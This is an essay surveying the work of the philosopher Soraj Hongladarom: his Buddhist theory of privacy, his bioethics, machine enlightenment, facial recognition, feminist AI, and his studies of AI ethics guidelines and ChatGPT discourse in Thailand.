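The Swedish philosopher Göran Collste, who hosted Hongladarom at Linköping University in 2008, had published an argument against views like his. It was a response to two Japanese scholars, Yohko Orito and Kiyoshi Murata, who denied that a right to privacy is universal. Collste argued that every culture consists of individuals and that being an individual requires some privacy. In his view, cultures differ only over what is private, such as a woman's hair in some Muslim societies or a person's income in the West. Hongladarom replied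 that this assumes an ego that exists in its own right, which Buddhists dispute. But Collste may not need that assumption, because the conventional individuals whom Hongladarom accepts also live in every culture. Hongladarom also agrees that cultures share a minimal idea of keeping some information restricted, so the two philosophers are closer than his reply suggests.

The theory is most useful for group privacy. Researchers can learn about a whole population by mining genetic data, and others may then stigmatise its members, including people who never gave a sample. A privacy right that belongs to each individual separately protects them poorly in this case. Hongladarom does not treat the individual as basic, so he can ask directly what a group needs protection from.

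### Bioethics

His work on medicine began at about the same time as his work on the internet. In 1999 he published a Thai article in the journal of the Medical Association of Thailand on medical ethics in Thailand's changing culture. The following year he and five co-authors published a study of how to add the humanities to the medical curriculum.

In 2004 he published "Asian Bioethics Revisited: What Is It?, And Is There Such A Thing?" Some bioethicists had called for a distinct Asian bioethics because Asians and Westerners make and justify moral judgments differently. Critics called this relativism and pointed to what the two groups have in common. Hongladarom, who returned to the question in 2008, compares it to the dispute over privacy. Americans and Europeans agree that peeking into someone's house is wrong, though they tend to give different reasons. On this view, whether there is an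 Asian bioethics depends on whether one compares people's moral verdicts or their reasons for them.

The comparison works less well when people disagree about what to do. If a family asks a doctor to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, the doctor must either tell the patient or not, and moving to a more abstract level won't settle which.

In bioethics, Hongladarom uses a method from his work on information. He identifies the view of the person that an ethical rule assumes, replaces it with a Buddhist view, and checks whether the rule is still justified. He applies this method to genetic databases, which belong to both fields because they hold medical information that computers process. He argues that the individual is partly constructed from this information, and that it needs protection when exposure could bring stigma, as with a gene linked to schizophrenia. He is more concerned with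 whether only authorised people can use a database than with how much it contains.

The method still needs a source for the "ought". Hongladarom took up this problem in "Normativity in Buddhism and Its Application in Bioethics" (2020), which he first presented as a talk in Leuven, Belgium, in 2016. His other writings indicate his general approach. He groups Buddhist ethics with Aristotle's as broadly naturalist, and he told Tricycle that an action is good if it contributes to realising the final goal, which for Buddhists is enlightenment. This gives clear guidance to anyone who shares the goal, but a hospital also has to justify its rules to patients who don't. For them he would need the kind of thin, shared norm he looked for in his work on the internet. He saw no conflict between such norms and his religion, and in 2018 he published a reply to Ellen Zhang titled "Rights Can Coexist with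 Buddhism".

### Edited volumes and textbooks

Hongladarom's edited books cover a wider range of subjects than his own:

- *Information Technology Ethics: Cultural Perspectives* (2007), with Ess, collects work on information ethics in different cultures, including an early version of his Buddhist account of privacy.
- *Food Security and Food Safety for the Twenty-first Century* (2015) deals with the ethics of food and farming, a field in which his centre had hosted a conference.
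- *Love and Friendship Across Cultures* concerns a subject he had approached in *The Online Self*, where he asks whether online friends are real friends.
- *Philosophies of Appropriated Religions* (2023), which he edited with Jeremiah Joven Joaquin of De La Salle University in Manila, among others, is about religions that people have adopted from elsewhere and made their own.

The bookseller Hoepli's page for the last of these describes him as professor emeritus at Chulalongkorn and president of the Philosophy and Religion Society of Thailand. If the description dates from the book's publication, he had retired from his professorship by 2023.

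Hongladarom wrote two Thai textbooks, *Symbolic Logic* and *Philosophy of Language*. The second came out in the same year as his report on privacy, so he was still writing for students of standard analytic philosophy while he developed his Buddhist account.

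## From information ethics to the ethics of AI

Hongladarom has explained his change of subject in two interviews. In April 2024, after officially retiring from Chulalongkorn, he said in the Bangkok Podcast's *Philosopher Dr. Soraj Hongladarom on Buddhism, Ethics and AI* that he had trained in a technical area of early modern philosophy and found it "rather difficult" to continue in it after he came home. He ended up talking with doctors, journalists and law professors, and his interests broadened. In *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), an episode of The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology, he explained why he turned to Buddhism. He is a Buddhist, as he said 95 percent of Thais are, so he looks to Buddhism for answers that suit his own setting. He thinks they could be useful abroad too.

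This explains why he moved away from Kant and why his ethics draws on Buddhism, but not why he turned to AI. The Bangkok Podcast's hosts supply that explanation in their summary, where they write that the philosophy of technology today "of course, means AI".

His publications moved gradually from information ethics to the ethics of AI. He wrote about an internet forum in 1999, privacy in 2009, linked brains in 2014, big data in 2017 and AI in 2020. Each time he asked what the new technology meant for his older questions about persons and cultures. His early papers on medical ethics, and the doctors and lawyers at his centre, also fit what he says about the people around him.

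Funding and demand probably helped Hongladarom move into AI ethics, though he mentions neither. The Center for Science, Technology, and Society lists a project on AI ethics and Thailand's "socio-economic challenges", funded by Chulalongkorn's Ratchadapisek Fund. The project is undated, so the grant may have followed his interest in AI instead of causing it. AI ethics was also becoming a crowded field. In the 2024 article *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, Hongladarom cites an inventory that listed 167 sets of guidelines by April 2020.

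### Joined brains and big data

The best-documented step in Hongladarom's move from the online self to AI is *Brain-brain integration in 2035* (2015), a paper he first presented in Paris in June 2014. It starts from an experiment at the University of Washington. One man watched a video game but did not touch the controls. When he wanted to fire at a ship, a computer detected the signal in his brain and sent it over the internet to a second man, who sat with his back to the screen. The second man's finger then pressed the key.

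Hongladarom asks who the second man's finger belonged to while the first man controlled it. He applies a test from a Buddhist text, under which a body part belongs to a self if that self can control it. By this test, the finger briefly belonged to the first man. If each man could move the other's finger, their selves would overlap. Hongladarom thinks that a close enough link could merge two minds for the length of a task.

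The test is too broad, since a garage door does not become part of the woman who opens it by remote control. The best-known Buddhist argument from control also has the opposite purpose, which is to show that the body is not the self. The Buddha points out that nobody can simply command the body to be as he wishes.

The paper's discussion of responsibility is closer to the ethics of AI. Hongladarom thinks that people with joined brains would usually share responsibility, just as a footballer can't disown his team's result by saying that he lost himself in the game. But he holds that if the link produced a new consciousness that made its own decisions, that consciousness would be responsible for them, although it would vanish when the link was cut. The two people would remain "materially responsible", because the brains were theirs. Similarly, when an AI system makes a decision that no individual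 chose, someone must still answer for it.

He also extended his theory of privacy to linked brains. He proposed installing a kind of firewall, separating the brains as soon as a task was over, and limiting governments to enforcing privacy. He feared that officials might otherwise read or rewrite citizens' memories. He admitted that merged minds were unlikely even by 2035, but argued that ethicists who wait for a technology to arrive can only "muse after the fact".

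PhilPeople also lists a 2017 chapter by Hongladarom on big data, digital traces and the self, and a 2020 work in which he argued that sharing-economy businesses, which depend on trust and reputation, must protect the privacy of the people whose data they gather. In both he was already writing about personal data, which much of machine learning uses.

### *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*

*The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) has seven chapters. After an introduction, Hongladarom sets out a Buddhist view of nature and personhood and asks whether robots can be persons. The fourth chapter introduces machine enlightenment, and the last three cover autonomous technology, privacy and big data, and AI for social justice and equality. His earlier books had covered personhood and privacy, but not machine enlightenment.

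Hongladarom's ideal of "machine enlightenment" is a machine that is excellent in both senses of "good", for which Thai has separate words. Calling a car good can mean that it rarely breaks down or that it is ethical. He told The Good Robot that Plato and Aristotle connected the two senses and that Buddhists do too. The publisher's summary of *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* describes the ethical side as realising that all things are interdependent and committing to relieve all beings of suffering.

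The publisher also writes that the machine "needs to aspire" to ethical perfection, but Hongladarom calls the term a metaphor. In 2022 he said that no machine would become conscious "anytime soon", let alone enlightened, though he joked that nobody knows about the next hundred years. Buddhists may not reach enlightenment in one lifetime, but the goal still gives their rules a direction. He thinks rules for machines should likewise lead toward a perfectly good technology.

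If the machine isn't conscious, someone else has to do the realising and committing, and in his interviews Hongladarom gives this job to the people who build it. He warns against technologists who put a wall around themselves and use technology only to get rich, and says that coders can't work as if they lived in a vacuum. Machine enlightenment is therefore mostly a demand on engineers and companies, though the name partly hides this. The concept usefully makes ethics part of a product's quality, like reliability, so an engineer who ignores ethics has done the job badly.

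Hongladarom concedes that a Buddhist code of conduct for AI would not look "terribly different" from the European Union's. It would include privacy, transparency and accountability. He says Buddhism would add more emphasis on inclusiveness and inequality. But in his 2024 article he reports that justice and fairness are already among the most common principles in a study of 84 guidelines from the West and Japan. He mainly offers new reasons for these principles, as he did with privacy.

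The sociologist James Hughes reviewed the book for the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*. Hughes (2021) credits Hongladarom with "a wide familiarity" with an enormous literature and says that he uses Buddhist ideas to provide "pointers" to ethical AI. Booksellers reprint this line, but they choose praise, so it is a poor guide to any objections Hughes had. Even so, "pointers" is a modest word for a book that proposes a standard for every guideline. The journal's page for the review has no reply from Hongladarom, only a reader's suggestion that a bodhisattva, a being who works to free others from suffering, might take the form of a benevolent computer. In the same journal the next year, Hongladarom reviewed *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* by Peter Hershock, the main speaker at his centre's 2011 workshop.

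### A test case: facial recognition

Hongladarom's example of a risky technology is facial recognition. He told The Good Robot about a Thai company that was developing it and knew of the ethical problems. Such a company could sell the same system to a hospital, to find patients with dementia who have wandered off, and to the police, for use at a demonstration.

Technical excellence requires the system to identify people reliably, which it could do in both places. The ethical requirement is stricter. In an article for *MIT Technology Review*, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises, Hongladarom argued that people should use facial recognition only if they can show that it reduces suffering. The hospital can probably show this. The police would have to show that watching demonstrators relieves more suffering than it causes. Hongladarom also worries about the power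 such systems give a state over its citizens.

At the demonstration, a system that identifies people more reliably may do more harm because it makes it easier for the police to intimidate them. An engineer who wants both kinds of excellence will see this problem but won't find a solution in the ideal. The test of suffering also depends on who measures the suffering, since a police chief can reply that cameras catch murderers, and sometimes he will be right. Hongladarom sensibly wants legal rules that deter abuse without "crippling innovation", but legislators would still have to decide where to set the limit.

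He returned to the technology in a paper on "machine hermeneutics". Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, and he argues that machines now do interpretive tasks that only humans used to do. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he means existing machines and makes no claim about conscious ones. In the example, the system interprets a pattern of pixels as a particular person, and the police act on that interpretation. They may go to the wrong house even though nobody meant any harm, so the builders' good intentions are not enough.

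### Compassion and inclusion

Hongladarom next applied Buddhist values to self-driving cars. Philosophers often discuss these cars through the trolley problem, in which a vehicle will kill some people unless it turns and kills others. In a 2022 chapter on autonomous vehicles and "drivers' school", he and a co-author ask whether every culture would accept the same solution to such problems. They doubt it, and look to Buddhist philosophy, especially the virtue of compassion, for another approach. They suggest that vehicles should first learn under supervision.

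This is a natural way to think about a virtue, because people also become compassionate through practice and correction. But a car learns whatever its instructors reward. If they reward fast journeys, it will learn to drive fast, and it will slow down for a hesitant old man only if they reward that too. So the compassion has to come from the instructors, as the enlightenment does in his book.

Hongladarom's work on feminist AI began with a concern for inclusiveness. His centre took part in a multinational project, with funding from Canada's IDRC, on how to create AI with less racial and sexual bias. The project was meant, in the words of its title, to take feminist AI "From Paper to Prototype to Pilot". In 2023 he edited the volume *Feminist AI in Southeast Asia*. In the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, he describes his work as "more theoretical" and says that equality, relationality and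 inclusiveness, the central ideas of his Buddhist book, fit well with feminist AI.

He made the argument on The Good Robot. If all things are interdependent, people should care about everyone they are connected with, so designers should not neglect any group. The argument is weakest in moving from interdependence to equality, since a master and a servant depend on each other, and the master may even be kind, without the two being equals. Hongladarom told the Bangkok Podcast that traditional Siam, a Buddhist society, was strictly hierarchical, with the king at the top and farmers at the bottom. He also said that his Thai students need time to appreciate equality, though he believes Buddhist thought contains a foundation for it. He may be right, but that foundation was there for centuries without producing equality, so feminism probably contributes more to the partnership than he suggests.

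### What guidelines have in common

Much of his later work concerns the rules that governments and companies write. In December 2020, he argued on AsiaGlobal Online that Asian countries must collaborate to govern AI because others can use it to collect data and manipulate people. Southeast Asian countries later collaborated to some extent. According to LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024), EU representatives toured the region in early 2023 to promote European rules, but officials in several countries thought the EU was moving too quickly. In February 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations released its own guide. The guide is voluntary, so it can't stop a government or company determined to use AI to collect data or manipulate people.

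He then studied Thailand's first national AI ethics guideline. The digital economy ministry drafted it with Microsoft Thailand and Mahidol University, as VietnamPlus' *Thailand drafts AI ethics guidelines* reported, and its first principle was that AI should serve the country's competitiveness and sustainable development. In *The Thailand national AI ethics guideline* (2021), Hongladarom examines the guideline's history and content, compares it with leading guidelines from elsewhere, and asks how it fits into the country's political struggles. He concludes that it is "ambivalent and paradoxical" because Thailand wants to join the advanced economies and also keep its traditional values, and has not resolved the tension.

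Hongladarom later wondered how competitiveness could count as an ethical principle. He attributes its inclusion to the Thai bureaucracy's decades of talk about economic development. His explanation is plausible, though Microsoft's role makes it harder to treat the text as evidence of Thai culture alone.

With his research assistant, Jerd Bandasak, he then widened the study to every non-Western guideline available in English or Thai. In *Non-western AI ethics guidelines* (2023), they look for cultural elements and find that the documents mostly use the same language as Western ones. On closer reading, though, many contain the instruction "Be ethical" without saying what that involves, and one Chinese guideline lists harmony as a principle. Hongladarom and Bandasak conclude that shared norms rest on different cultures' desire to live and work together, and that no standard above all cultures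 is needed.

He gave a simpler version on the Bangkok Podcast. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, needs no ethics, but two people need some agreement. The internet and AI have created a global community, so its members have to negotiate their norms. They already agree that AI should not deceive them, he said, but they disagree about how much personal information it should hold.

In his 2024 article, which followed a conference in Taipei on Buddhism and AI, he sought a firmer basis for ethics than negotiation. He complained that guidelines lack a theory explaining their principles. He found Kant's ethics too abstract for Asia and thought utilitarianism, which judges acts by the pleasure they produce, left out what gives life meaning. Western virtue ethics came closer, but he preferred Buddhism because it also has a developed account of reality. He argued that everyone wants happiness and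 wants to avoid suffering, and that all cultures share the same material world, so an ethics based on these facts could support a global system of regulation without requiring people to become Buddhists or use Buddhist terms.

This is hard to reconcile with the previous year's paper. A fact about reality that binds every culture looks very much like the standard above cultures that he and Jerd had said was unnecessary. It also resembles Floridi's appeal to a shared infosphere, which Hongladarom had criticised in 2008. He could answer that Buddhism gives the reasons people should agree and that negotiation is how they come to do so.

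A bigger problem is that the common wish to avoid suffering does not by itself create a duty to others. A company that profits from spying can accept that everyone has this wish and still care only about its owners' happiness. Buddhist ethics gets from the wish to the duty through non-self, because someone who sees no fixed boundary between himself and others has less reason to favour himself. The global version loses this step if it leaves out the Buddhist account of the self, but many people will reject it if it keeps that account. Hongladarom returned to the subject in "Universal Values in AI Ethics", a chapter published in 2025.

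### ChatGPT and Thai regulation

ChatGPT let him study what Thais thought of AI outside official documents. He and Suppanat Sakprasert looked at the many workshops that taught people to write prompts for it. In *Ethical implications of Thai ChatGPT public discourses* (2024), they find that the organisers wanted to profit from the demand, while the public felt they had to benefit from the technology. They think this attitude was more prominent in Thailand than in the West, where people were more critical, and that it should lead to a debate about regulation. However, workshops are a biased sample, because people who sign up to learn prompting are likely to be enthusiasts in any country.

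Hongladarom said in an interview for van der Vaeren (2023), *Fortune or calamity?*, that the Thai government also encouraged this enthusiasm, to prevent a backlash like the earlier one against genetically modified organisms. Chulalongkorn encouraged staff and students to use ChatGPT, partly to improve their English. The university knew that students could ask ChatGPT for deliberate mistakes to make the text look like their own. Hongladarom said that ChatGPT fabricates content with "no human value, no empirical value". This was too harsh even in 2023, since his university found ChatGPT useful for correcting grammar, and it describes current systems even less accurately.

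He continued to speak about AI after leaving his Chulalongkorn chair. On 25 March 2025 he gave the opening talk at a bioethics conference in Bangkok on the social, legal and ethical issues of AI. The *Abstracts of the 23rd Asian Bioethics Conference* (2025) list him as "Founding Director" of the centre at Chulalongkorn.

Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency published another guideline, on AI security, on 1 October 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI Alert*. Digital Watch's *New public guidance launched to promote responsible AI use in Thailand* describes a draft guide that advises citizens to check AI output and report scams and harmful content. In March 2026 the country's first unified AI law was still being written, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reported in *Comprehensive Policy* (2026), and sector regulators were issuing their own guidance in the meantime. The national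 policy aims to have its framework in place by 2027. Economic competitiveness, the principle that had puzzled Hongladarom, is still one of its two main goals, alongside a better quality of life.
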